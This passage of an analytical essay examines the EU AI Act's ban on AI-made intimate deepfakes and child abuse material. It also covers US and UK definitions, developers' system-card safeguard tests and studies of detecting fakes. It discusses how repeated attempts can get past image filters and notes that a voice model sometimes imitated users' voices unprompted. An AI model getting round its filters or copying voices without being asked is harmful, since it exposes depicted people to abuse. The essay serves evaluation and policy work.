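Paragraph 1b excludes some edits from point (ba). A system's change to existing material does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of any depicted intimate parts nor alters the nature of any depicted sexual activity. Recital 12 gives the examples of changing the background, adding a text heading, and improving the contrast or brightness.

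This is the ban's only comparison between two pictures, and its baseline is the original. Removing a swimsuit clearly increases exposure, and so does removing a newspaper's blur from someone's body. Brightening a photograph is usually harmless, but brightening one taken in a dark bedroom could reveal parts of the body that were too dark to see. The recital treats "mere enhancement" as exempt and any increase in exposure as covered, so the result of the edit should matter more than the name of the tool.

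An exempt edit can still do harm. Someone could use a model to replace the bedroom in a genuine intimate photograph of a woman with her office, or to add her name as a heading. Neither edit exposes more of her body, but both could make the picture more harmful to her. Other laws may cover these edits, particularly if the person who made them shares the picture.

Face swaps raise a more serious problem of wording. Putting a woman's face on a performer's body in a pornographic video reveals no more of the body and doesn't change the sexual activity, so a literal reading of paragraph 1b might exempt the kind of fake that made the word "deepfake" famous. A better reading is that the system has generated intimate material of the woman, not merely retouched it, because no such material existed before the swap and afterwards there is a realistic video of her apparently having sex. This reading fits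 the purpose of the ban, and a court would probably prefer it.

### Material that shows children

Point (bb) takes its definition from Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's criminal-law directive on the sexual abuse of children. The point itself does not use the word "realistic" or mention identity or consent. Article 2(c) of the directive covers depictions of a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes, and the same kinds of depiction of anyone who appears to be a child. It also covers "realistic images" that show a child in either of these ways. Article 2(e) covers live performances.

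Realism therefore matters for child sexual abuse material too, but mainly for pictures of children who don't exist. The directive can cover these pictures only through its category of realistic images, since they depict no real child. A purely cartoonish drawing probably falls outside that category. An altered photograph of a real child may already be material that "visually depicts a child", a category with no realism requirement. On that reading, even a crude edit could count.

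Recital 12 defines realism only for intimate material, so it is uncertain whether "realistic" in the directive means the same thing. Paragraph 1b does not apply to child sexual abuse material either. Point (bb) has an exception for people who have a legal right to handle the material. Under Recital 13, these people can include evaluators who test whether a system complies.

### When a system becomes illegal

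A system isn't illegal just because it produced a picture that meets these definitions. The AI Act distinguishes providers, who put a system on the market or into service, from deployers, who use it. Under paragraph 1a, a provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce the prohibited material. For example, the provider of a website that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs would still break the ban after adding a few filters.

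Most image models have no such purpose. Their providers break the ban only if prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The rule for providers can be written like this:

banned = intended purpose OR (foreseeable AND reproducible AND easy to reach AND inadequately safeguarded)

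"Easy to reach" means without significant technical modification. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions all help determine what is foreseeable and reproducible. A general photo editor that undresses people in photos on request, with no filter, meets all four conditions in the brackets. If the provider adds effective filters, the same editor becomes lawful, even though its model is just as capable. Recital 12 explicitly leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to generate and manipulate images.

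Models that people can download are harder to judge. If a developer removes nude pictures from the training data, and a user has to train the model for several days on new images before it can produce nude pictures, that looks like significant technical modification. The case is less clear if someone else has already done the training and published a small add-on file that anyone can install in two minutes. The developer could say that the add-on is still a significant change to the model, while a regulator could reply that installing it requires no skill. The article does not define "significant", and the word's meaning could determine how the ban affects open image models.

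"Reproducible" has no numerical threshold either. Suppose each request for a nude of a real person has an independent 0.5% chance of getting past a filter. A user who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one picture. If the service closes the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5%, at least until the user opens another account. Whether the outcome is reproducible therefore depends on both how good the filter is and how many attempts the service allows. Recital 12 lists both output filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards.

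Deployers break the ban only when they use a system to make prohibited material. Someone who retouches holiday photographs with a poorly protected editor does not break it, and neither does someone whose innocent request accidentally produces a nude. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the measure is "not a strict prohibition" because it depends on intended purpose and use rather than on the technology itself. That description fits the rule for deployers but understates the rule for providers, who can break the ban without wanting anyone to make a nude picture.

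Another gap is that the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A schoolboy who uses an app to make a nude image of a classmate for his own amusement may therefore escape the ban on use, though the company that supplied the app does not. His conduct has to be dealt with under criminal law. Seck and Maier point to an EU directive on violence against women that from 2027 will make it a crime in every member state to produce or alter such material and then make it accessible to the public.

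### No comparison with ordinary editing tools

The provider test combines realism, ease and safeguards, but does not include uplift. A provider can't defend itself by arguing that someone could have made the same nude image in Photoshop in an evening, and a regulator doesn't have to show that the model made anything faster or cheaper.

The test sets no threshold for how many images a system can produce per hour, which is slightly surprising because Recital 11 justifies the ban partly on the ground that these systems "enable abuse at scale". A system that produces one fake nude an hour can be just as illegal as one that produces sixty. The phrase about technical modification is a rough measure of how easily people can make the images. It resembles the novice success share, but without subtracting what the same novices could do by hand.

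Leaving out the comparison seems sensible for this harm. A lifelike nude made without consent wrongs the person in it even if it could have been made another way, and few legitimate users lose anything when a service refuses the request. Without the comparison, regulators also don't have to decide whether Photoshop's own generative features belong in the baseline. However, a regulator with few staff can't use the test to determine which of two illegal systems adds more to the number of victims, and would need separate evidence for that.

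The same approach would work badly for false evidence or political fakes. A law against any system that could foreseeably produce a realistic picture of a damaged car would apply to nearly every image model, including those people use for advertising and insurance training. Point (ba) needs no baseline largely because it covers a narrow range of outputs.

### "Reasonable and adequate" has no pass mark

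One objection to the provider test is that nobody can tell in advance which safeguards are good enough. Paragraph 1a requires measures that "reliably prevent" prohibited output and correct misuse that people observe or report. It doesn't specify how many requests a filter must block, who writes the requests, or how hard testers must try to get around the filter, so two competent laboratories could test the same service and reach opposite conclusions.

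Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output in each specific case. The provider must account for known and foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards without significant technical modification. The recital lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, and setting up a procedure for reporting and removing material. Which measures are reasonable depends on the system. When people circumvent the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether the release was open source.

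This helps, but it sets no threshold for compliance. "Sufficiently reduce" is as vague as "adequate" and sounds weaker than the article's "reliably prevent". A filter that cuts prohibited outputs from 90% of requests to 2% greatly reduces them, but a determined user can still get a prohibited picture within a few dozen attempts.

The reference to the state of the art is more useful, because an evaluator can compare a provider's measures with what the best services do. The requirement also becomes stricter as safeguards improve, whereas some safety frameworks let a developer relax its protections when a competitor has weaker ones. If the whole industry had poor filters, a provider that matched the state of the art could still fail, because it must also show that its safeguards work.

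There are reasons to leave out a number. A law that required filters to block 99% of a published list of prompts would encourage providers to block that list and little else. Attack methods also change faster than EU legislation. But the vagueness is a problem because the fines are large. According to the Commission, they go up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher limit applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €140 million, while a small nudification business with a turnover of €3 million would face at most €210,000.

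National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, will have to decide what is adequate in practice. People can complain to them or go to court. In June 2026 Soares reported that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. They complement older guidelines on the AI Act's other prohibitions. The Commission describes those older guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The new guidelines will presumably have the same status. A provider that follows them will have a good argument before a regulator, but a court could still interpret "reproducible" or "adequate" differently.

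### Deepfakes that need only a label

The AI Act regulates most other realistic fakes much less strictly. It defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Article 50 requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. This duty covers both a fake speech by a minister and a fake photograph of a collapsed bridge.

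This realism test is about deception, unlike the one for intimate material. The image of the nude politician on a dragon would hardly seem authentic to anyone, so it may not be a deepfake under the AI Act, but point (ba) still covers it. Both sets of rules apply to a lifelike nude in an ordinary bedroom, and labelling the picture does not make it lawful.

The Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, published in November 2026, make the deepfake test objective and do not require the deployer to intend to deceive, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). The identity requirement is also looser than in point (ba). The National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), which summarises a May draft of those guidelines, reports that content that looks or sounds like a real person needs a label even if it depicts no real individual.

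Jones Walker points out that the people most responsible for fraud and impersonation are the least likely to label their output. Article 50(2) therefore separately requires providers to mark their systems' output in a form that software can detect, whatever the user wants. Deployers can't use this mark in place of a visible label, because viewers can't see it.

In the text that Jarovsky quotes, the marking duty does not apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or does not substantially alter the user's input or its semantics (what the content conveys). Correcting the colours in a photograph should be exempt. Changing €18 to €78 on a picture of a receipt alters very few pixels but changes what the receipt proves, so a provider would struggle to argue that the meaning is intact. The provider might still argue that replacing a digit is standard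 editing, since people have done it by hand for decades.

The exemption depends on what an edit does to the content, regardless of whether the model makes the edit easier. A photograph therefore needs no mark if a tool only corrects its colours, even if the tool processes ten thousand photographs a minute.

### American and British definitions

Legislators elsewhere have mostly regulated images rather than the tools that make them. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law of 2025, makes it a crime in defined circumstances to publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable person, and requires platforms to remove such material after a valid request. A forgery must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the person when a reasonable person views it as a whole. It can be made with AI, other software or any other technological means, so a skilled Photoshop composite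 counts just as a nudification app's output does.

This realism test is much stricter than the one in Recital 12. A lifelike nude with a visible fault in the hands might be credible enough to fall under the EU ban but still be distinguishable from a real photograph. The dragon picture would surely fail the American test, and so would the crude composite that a whole school knows is fake, so the American definition leaves out some pictures that can humiliate people without deceiving viewers.

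In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 defines a "pseudo-photograph" as an image that appears to be a photograph, whether made by computer graphics or in any other way. The image counts as showing a child if it gives the impression that the person shown is a child, even if the child is unidentified or does not exist. Legislators added the term in 1994, long before image generators, and it covers the generators' output without amendment because the definition does not depend on how an image is made.

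An English court also considered how crude a fake can be in *Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), where the image was parts of two photographs taped together. The court decided that it did not appear to be a photograph because it was obviously made of two pieces, but added that a photocopy of it could well count. Copying would hide the join without making the picture more convincing as a record of a real event. The test is therefore whether the image looks like a photograph, and even a fairly poor image generator can produce one that does.

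| Definition | Realism test | Identity test | Does the method matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, point (ba): intimate material | Face, voice or body shown in a credible, lifelike way; the setting may be absurd | Identifiable real person | Yes, only AI systems |
| EU AI Act, point (bb): child sexual abuse material | Expressly required only for the category of "realistic images" | None; the child may be invented | Yes, only AI systems |
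| EU AI Act: "deep fake" | Would falsely appear authentic or truthful | Resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events | Yes, only AI output; the separate marking duty exempts standard editing |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act: "digital forgery" | A reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic depiction | Identifiable person | Hardly, any technological means will do |
| Protection of Children Act 1978: "pseudo-photograph" | Appears to be a photograph | None; gives the impression of a child | No |

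One evaluation isn't enough for all these laws. Suppose testers show a panel a hundred AI-made nudes of consenting adult volunteers, mixed with genuine photographs, and the panel identifies 90 of the fakes. Under the American definition, the model looks fairly harmless because most of its pictures are distinguishable from real ones. The result is of little use under point (ba), since all hundred pictures may show credible bodies and recognisable faces. For that test, the testers would have to ask the panel whether each picture shows a lifelike body and whom it depicts, and find out how easily an ordinary user could get the same pictures from the system with its safeguards on.

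## What developers test before release

When a company releases an image or voice model, it often publishes a system card or model card that describes the model's safeguards and some of the tests the company ran. These tests mostly measure how often the finished product refuses or blocks requests that break the company's own rules. A regulator applying the laws above would want to know whether an ordinary user can get a lifelike picture of a recognisable person, but the cards include few tests of how well the models can fake people or voices, and hardly any comparisons with ordinary editing tools.

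### Two documents from 2024

Google's *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on a text-to-image model, includes a short section on dangerous capabilities. The testers looked at fraud, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access), fooling image-recognition software, and steganography (hiding data inside a picture). They tried to produce fake login pages, phishing alerts, fake credentials, malicious QR codes and signatures. They found no evidence of dangerous capabilities beyond what malicious people could already get from other tools, such as open-source image generators or even an online image search.

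This is an uplift comparison, and image search is a sensible baseline for some of it. Anyone can find a screenshot of a bank's real login page, so a model that draws one adds little. Image search is a worse baseline for signatures, because it may turn up a president's but probably not a landlord's. The open-source generators are a post-AI baseline, which can drift as those generators improve. Google doesn't report how many attempts the testers made, what counted as a success, or whether anyone tried the same tasks with image search or the open-source generators.

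The tests of picture quality in the same report are far more thorough. Google collected 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people, who compared Imagen 3 with five other models without knowing which model had made which picture. They judged which picture they preferred, which was more appealing and which fitted the prompt better. Google could have used the same method to test whether a fake credential looked genuine, by mixing it with real credentials and Photoshop forgeries.

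OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a model that can hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI treated voice generation as a risk in itself, because a model that can imitate anyone's voice from a short clip could help with impersonation fraud and false information. It therefore allowed only preset voices, made with voice actors, and trained the model to use only those. A separate classifier checked the audio as the model spoke and stopped the output if it didn't match the selected voice.

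OpenAI tested this classifier on other preset voices, on clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and on recordings of people. Recall, the share of wrong voices that the classifier caught, was 1.0 in English and in other languages. Precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI warned that the system might cut off non-English conversations unnecessarily. The perfect recall applies to "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice, a phrase OpenAI doesn't define, and the card gives no sample size.

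For a service with a short list of permitted voices, a fairly good safeguard test is to check whether the classifier blocks every other voice. The classifier doesn't have to detect whether a fake would deceive a listener. A company that sells voice cloning can't block every unlisted voice, because its product is copying new ones.

The GPT-4o system card also describes rare cases in OpenAI's testing in which the model began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. GPT-4o could therefore copy a voice it had just heard, at least sometimes, but OpenAI published no measure of how close the copies were.

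### The image cards of 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it wrote that it had focused on "marginal risks". It seems to have used the term differently from Kapoor and colleagues, since it was comparing the new generator with its own earlier one, DALL·E. The first new capability it listed was turning one image into another. OpenAI was right to single this out, because someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate starts with a photograph of her.

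For ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and generated 3,112 images from them. An automated grader classified each image ten times, and by consensus 685 images, or 22.0%, broke the company's rules. OpenAI then checked how many of these its safeguards would have stopped. The image filter caught 598, and the prompt filter caught another 60. That left 27 forbidden images, so 99.1% of all outputs counted as safe.

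OpenAI ran the same prompts through the model's "thinking" mode, which reasons and searches the web before generating an image. OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough forbidden images to study.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Share that broke the rules before blocking | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the safeguards missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
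| Forbidden images left over, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The last row is the product of the two above it:

forbidden images shown = v × m

Here v is the share of prompts for which the model makes a forbidden image, and m is the share of those images that the safeguards miss. The two modes had nearly equal rates of safe outputs, 99.1% and 99.2%. The instant mode made forbidden images more than three times as often, but its filters caught a larger share of them.

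This calculation is no longer possible for OpenAI's next model, ChatGPT Images 2.5. The September 2026 card divides the results into safe images, blocked requests and unsafe images that got through. The blocked requests appear to include both prompts the system stopped before generating an image and images it stopped afterwards, so readers can't tell how often the model would have made the forbidden image.

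The share of prompts that led to an unsafe image was 1.09% for the main version of the new model, 1.41% for a second version called Flare, and 1.64% for the baseline, Images 2.0. In the sexual category, the main version's rate was 0.52%, a quarter of the 2.07% for Images 2.0. Those percentages would match one unsafe image from the new model and four from Images 2.0 on a set of 193 prompts. If those are the real counts, the 95% confidence interval for the new model's rate runs from almost zero to nearly 3%. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe images is statistically significant.

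The main version did worst on "wrongdoing", presumably the category for forged receipts and other aids to fraud. In that category, 2.86% of prompts led to an unsafe image, compared with 2.45% for the older model, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

None of these figures separates the editing of uploaded photographs from generation. OpenAI has a safeguard that checks an uploaded picture and the instruction together to catch malicious edits, but it gives no score for it. "Image-based requests" appear only in a category called "other", along with religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards and compromising depictions of real people. The main version's rate for the whole category was 1.64%. If the service blocked almost every nude described in words but was much worse at refusing to undress someone in an uploaded photograph, these results would not show it.

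Another gap is that single-prompt tests don't cover repeated edits, and people rarely stop at one. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues point out that a forger can repair visible flaws step by step, and they recommend testing whole sequences of edits. They also describe how reporters at two Chinese news outlets, Jiemian News and ThePaper, tried replacing the portraits, names and dates on pictures of identity documents. This was a small capability test of editing, which the cards lack, though Wu and colleagues caution that it doesn't measure how reliably the models forge documents.

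### What a low violation rate shows

If 1% of prompts of a given kind produce the requested image, a person who sends such a prompt to the service will usually fail to get it. That matters to parents and regulators, and it bears on whether the provider's safeguards are adequate under EU law. But the rate doesn't show whether the model is able to make the image, because a model that can't make it and a capable model that always refuses would both score zero.

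Even v, the rate before blocking, only partly measures ability. OpenAI says the thinking mode produced fewer forbidden images because it was trained to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures. The mode uses reasoning and web search to improve the picture, so it is probably at least as capable as the instant mode. To find out what it can do, testers would need a version without this training.

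If people could download Images 2.0 and run it without OpenAI's filters, m would be 1, and the 22% in the table would be a better guide than the 99.1%. The 22% would still not be an upper limit, because users could train the model not to refuse.

The grader also checks whether a picture breaks OpenAI's rules, not whether it is good enough to do harm, so a clumsy picture and a flawless one may both count as violations. This is a fair proxy for harm with a fake nude, which can do harm even if it is clumsy, but it reveals little about whether a forged receipt would work. An accounts clerk will notice if the items don't add up to the total, and grading for policy violations doesn't particularly call for checking the sum.

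The published rates also don't measure how many harmful pictures reach people. OpenAI says it chose difficult prompts and that ordinary requests would give different results. But people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models, according to an OpenAI figure reported by The Next Web that nobody has independently audited. If one in a million of those images were a fake nude of a real person, that would be 3,000 a week.

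The tests also don't measure how many usable fakes a person could make in an hour. OpenAI advertises that Images 2.5 generates pictures faster, so that users can "create and iterate in less time". That speed would also save time for someone making fakes of forty classmates.

### Biology gets the capability test

The cards describe only one proper capability test with a harm criterion, and it concerns biological weapons. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and had a bioweapons expert examine the results. In a few cases, the expert judged the pictures accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it would use for a model with high biological capability.

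For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted the biology and cybersecurity questions it normally gives to language models. The image model had to produce an image showing its working and a final answer, and OpenAI graded the answer. The model stayed below the "High" threshold in both fields, though OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

There is no test for deepfakes like the one for biology. The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 both mention the risk from greater realism, but neither contains a measurement of it. Such a test would be easy to design. For example, claims handlers could examine a mix of real and fake photographs of damaged cars and say which claims they would pay.

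The difference comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds. OpenAI says the framework prepares for "new risks of severe harm" in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Synthetic media is not among them. Google DeepMind's approach also leaves out harms on the scale of a fake picture.

There is a case for leaving sexual deepfakes out of the dangers a company tracks. A company that tracks too many dangers may do a poor job on the worst ones, and OpenAI's ordinary rules already forbid sexual deepfakes. A company that intends to block every fake nude also doesn't need to know how good its model is at making them.

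I think the argument is weaker than it looks, because the severity of a single incident is a poor guide to total harm when a tool makes incidents easy to repeat. One fake nude does far less harm than a pandemic, but a model used by hundreds of millions of people could be used to harm a great many victims. A company also has to decide how good its filters need to be and whether to release a model's weights, and both decisions depend on what the model can do without safeguards.

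### Voice models in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models, released in July 2026, that can listen and speak at the same time. Its numerical results concern what the models say. OpenAI took difficult recordings from users who had agreed to share them, generated responses with the model, and measured the share that were safe. On requests about illegal behaviour, the main model scored 0.97, compared with 0.74 for its predecessor.

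The comparison favors the new model because OpenAI built the test around cases that older models had handled badly, so some improvement was likely even if the new model was no safer overall. More importantly, the categories include self-harm, sexual content and personal data, but not imitation. A model could pass every category while perfectly copying a real person's voice, as long as the words it spoke were harmless.

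OpenAI relied on red teamers to test voice cloning and impersonation. They tested the models without the surrounding filters and, in the first round, before any safety training, which is close to a capability test. OpenAI reports only that both areas were "policy-compliant by default", and gives no scores or number of attempts. The phrase could mean that the models can't imitate people, or that they can but didn't when the testers asked. It would be useful to know which, because GPT-4o had sometimes copied its users' voices by accident two years earlier.

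| Model and test | Kind of test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3: fake login pages, credentials, signatures | Uplift comparison, no figures | Open-source generators, image search |
| GPT-4o: classifier for voices off the preset list | Safeguard test | Nothing |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0: forbidden images before and after blocking | Safeguard test, with some evidence about the bare model | Its own thinking mode |
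| ChatGPT Images 2.0: biology infographics | Capability test | An expert's judgement of what would help a novice |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5: unsafe images shown | Safeguard test | ChatGPT Images 2.0 |
| GPT-Live: safety of spoken answers | Safeguard test | The previous voice models |
| GPT-Live: cloning and impersonation | Red teaming without filters, no figures | Nothing |

Only the first row has a baseline that includes an ordinary tool. These are also not the newest models. OpenAI's index of its cards, *Deployment safety*, lists later cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1. Comparing companies is even harder. Wu and colleagues reviewed public documents on image models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and others up to October 2026, and concluded that public sources lack the shared tasks and comparable outcomes needed to combine the risks into a single score.

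### Material that testers may not make

Evaluators can't test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material by asking for it and looking at the results, because making or possessing the images can be a crime. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that British developers could be criminally liable even if they made such images to test a model's safety. A tester would therefore commit the offence whenever the test exposed a failure in the safeguards.

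Developers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can remove abusive and sexual pictures from the training data and check whether a filter rejects a written request before the model generates an image. An evaluator can also test separately whether a model produces adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children. A model that can't produce nudity is less worrying, but one that can do both may be able to combine them, and the evaluator isn't allowed to test whether it can.

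Detection software provides another proxy. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, OpenAI describes using hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. This can't recognise a newly generated image. To detect new material, OpenAI runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on files users upload. OpenAI's guide for outside developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends Thorn's classifiers and Google's Content Safety API for the same purpose.

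The reliability of a test that uses a classifier depends on the classifier. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial products that detect new abuse material. Outsiders can hardly check these products because their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous results and the underlying data is illegal to possess. The article calls for model cards for these classifiers, and OpenAI now lists one for one of its own classifiers. OpenAI also mentions several sets of evaluations of its image generator for risks to minors, but the published results have no separate row for them.

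Under Recital 13 of the EU regulation, the new ban should not prevent red-teaming and evaluation of a system's compliance where national law provides a "without right" defence, which covers people who are entitled to handle the material. But a recital can't create a defence to a national criminal charge, so a laboratory still has to check the law of the country it works in.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), already largely exempted research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. This work must still comply with other EU law, so the main obstacle for testers is criminal law. Recital 13 mostly ensures that the ban doesn't add a second obstacle.

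The British government proposed a more direct solution in November 2025, an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers make regulations giving authorised testers a legal defence. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* explains that technology companies and child-safety charities could then examine models before release. The government argued that without such tests, developers can't tell when safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. Authorisation would come with rigorous conditions, according to the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

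With this defence, an authorised tester could measure v for child abuse material directly, instead of guessing it from adult nudity and a filter's refusals. But the power protects no one until ministers make the regulations and decide whom to authorise. An academic or small company they don't authorise would still lack this defence.

Testers need the protection because section 72 of the same legislation, the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing", including a program or a service, that somebody made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The section did not come into force when the Act received Royal Assent. Once it is in force, an evaluator who trains a downloaded model further, to learn the worst that a criminal could do with it, might be committing this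 offence before generating any images. The section has defences for criminal investigations, the security services and people assisting Ofcom with online safety, but none for independent researchers as such.

The proposed testing defence also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Because adults can consent, volunteers could also supply clothed photographs of themselves and agree to a test of whether a model can undress them, with strict rules about who sees the results and when the laboratory deletes them. This would measure the ability that the EU ban concerns, using the kind of photograph a real offender would upload. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no such test.

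## Experiments on telling fake images and voices from real ones

OpenAI's system cards report how often forbidden pictures get past the filters, while psychologists and computer scientists have spent years studying whether people mistake fakes for the real thing. They usually use a forced-choice test. A person sees one picture or hears one clip at a time, some genuine and some fake, and must call each one "real" or "fake", with no option of being unsure. For harms that depend on people believing a fake, the share of fakes called real estimates p, the share of attempts that meet the harm criterion.

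### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

The simplest result to report is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, but it can be badly misleading. A viewer who calls every picture real without looking scores 50% if half the pictures are fake, and 90% if one in ten is fake.

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people can tell fakes from genuine items, from bias, which is how readily they answer "fake" or "real" when they aren't sure. The hit rate is the share of fakes that people call fake. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that they wrongly call fake. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between them:

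d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who flags 84% of fakes and 16% of genuine items has a d′ of about 2, while someone who flags both equally often has a d′ of 0.

Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, found that viewers flagged 60% of edited photographs and 28% of unedited ones. The z values for these rates are 0.25 and −0.58, so d′ is about 0.84. Nightingale and colleagues report 0.80, probably because they calculated d′ for each viewer and then averaged the results.

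People with the same d′ can catch very different shares of equally lifelike fakes, depending on how suspicious they are. On the usual assumptions, these viewers would have caught 33% of the edited photographs if they had flagged only 10% of the genuine ones, and 80% if they had flagged half of the genuine ones.

An evaluator needs both sensitivity and the pass rate. Sensitivity better measures how lifelike a fake is, because it depends less on how suspicious the instructions made people. The pass rate is closer to the harm, because a scam can succeed whether the voice clone is good or the victim is trusting.

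### What "indistinguishable" means

A fake is statistically indistinguishable from the real thing if people flag it exactly as often as they flag genuine items, which makes d′ zero. That rate doesn't have to be 0% or 50%. In *DF26* (2026), a study of fake videos, viewers flagged 25.2% of the clips from a version of the generator LTX 2.3 and 24.0% of the genuine clips. The d′ is about 0.04, so they did barely better than guessing, although their 25.2% accuracy on the fakes alone looks far worse.

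Researchers often call fakes indistinguishable because a group of people failed to beat chance by a statistically significant margin. This is weak evidence because a small experiment can easily miss a small ability. For example, in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played cloned and human voices to 50 people. Their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.10, which was not significantly above zero, and the team concluded that listeners had "no sensitivity" to the difference. Six days later, the team played the same recordings, mixed with a third kind of voice, to another sample of 50. The average d′ was only slightly higher, at 0.13, but it was significantly above zero.

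The 95% confidence interval for the earlier result, calculated from the reported figures, is about −0.02 to 0.22. If the true value were 0.10, an experiment of that size would produce a significant result only about 40% of the time.

A better approach is to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval falls below that threshold. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at 55% accuracy, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.25 for a listener with no bias. Both of Lavan and colleagues' intervals would fall below it. This supports their conclusion better than the lack of statistical significance does, although the threshold was chosen after the results were known.

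People may also register differences between real and synthetic speech that they can't use when asked to tell the two apart. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, had 47 people mark the parts of recordings they suspected were synthetic. They detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels, but their ratings of qualities such as mechanicalness and expressiveness still differed between kinds of recording. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that after brief training, listeners' neural responses reflected acoustic differences between real and AI voices, but their answers got no better. If people can be taught to use these differences, they might detect voice clones that fool them today.

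### A baseline of hand-edited photographs

Nightingale and colleagues' experiment is a useful baseline for ordinary editing tools. Nightingale edited photographs of people in everyday scenes with GIMP, a free program similar to Photoshop. She airbrushed away sweat and wrinkles, added or removed objects such as a boat on a river, bent buildings and trees at odd angles, and removed or reversed shadows. Some pictures had all of these changes. Each of 707 people saw ten photographs, half of them edited, with no time limit. They typically took about 30 seconds per picture.

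Viewers were asked directly whether each picture had been digitally altered. They answered correctly 66% of the time but still missed 40% of the edited pictures. Those who flagged an edited picture were then asked to point to the change. Overall, they located 45% of the edits, compared with the 24% that random clicking would have found.

The original photographs came from the web, so someone might already have tampered with them. Nightingale and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 659 people and photographs that Nightingale had taken herself. These viewers were more suspicious and slightly worse at the task. They flagged more of the edited pictures (65%), but they also flagged 42% of the untouched ones, and d′ fell from 0.80 to 0.56.

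Physically impossible edits, such as a face lit from the wrong side, were easier to detect than plausible ones. Even so, people were poor at detecting such physical errors in the seven experiments reported in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019), although they did better when the errors were larger.

The 40% pass rate can't be generalized to all Photoshop edits. Removing sweat from someone's nose is a much easier deception than putting him in a room he never entered, but a careful forger wouldn't deliberately bend a bridge. One researcher also made all the edits, so they are weak evidence of what novices or professionals could do by hand.

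### Generated faces

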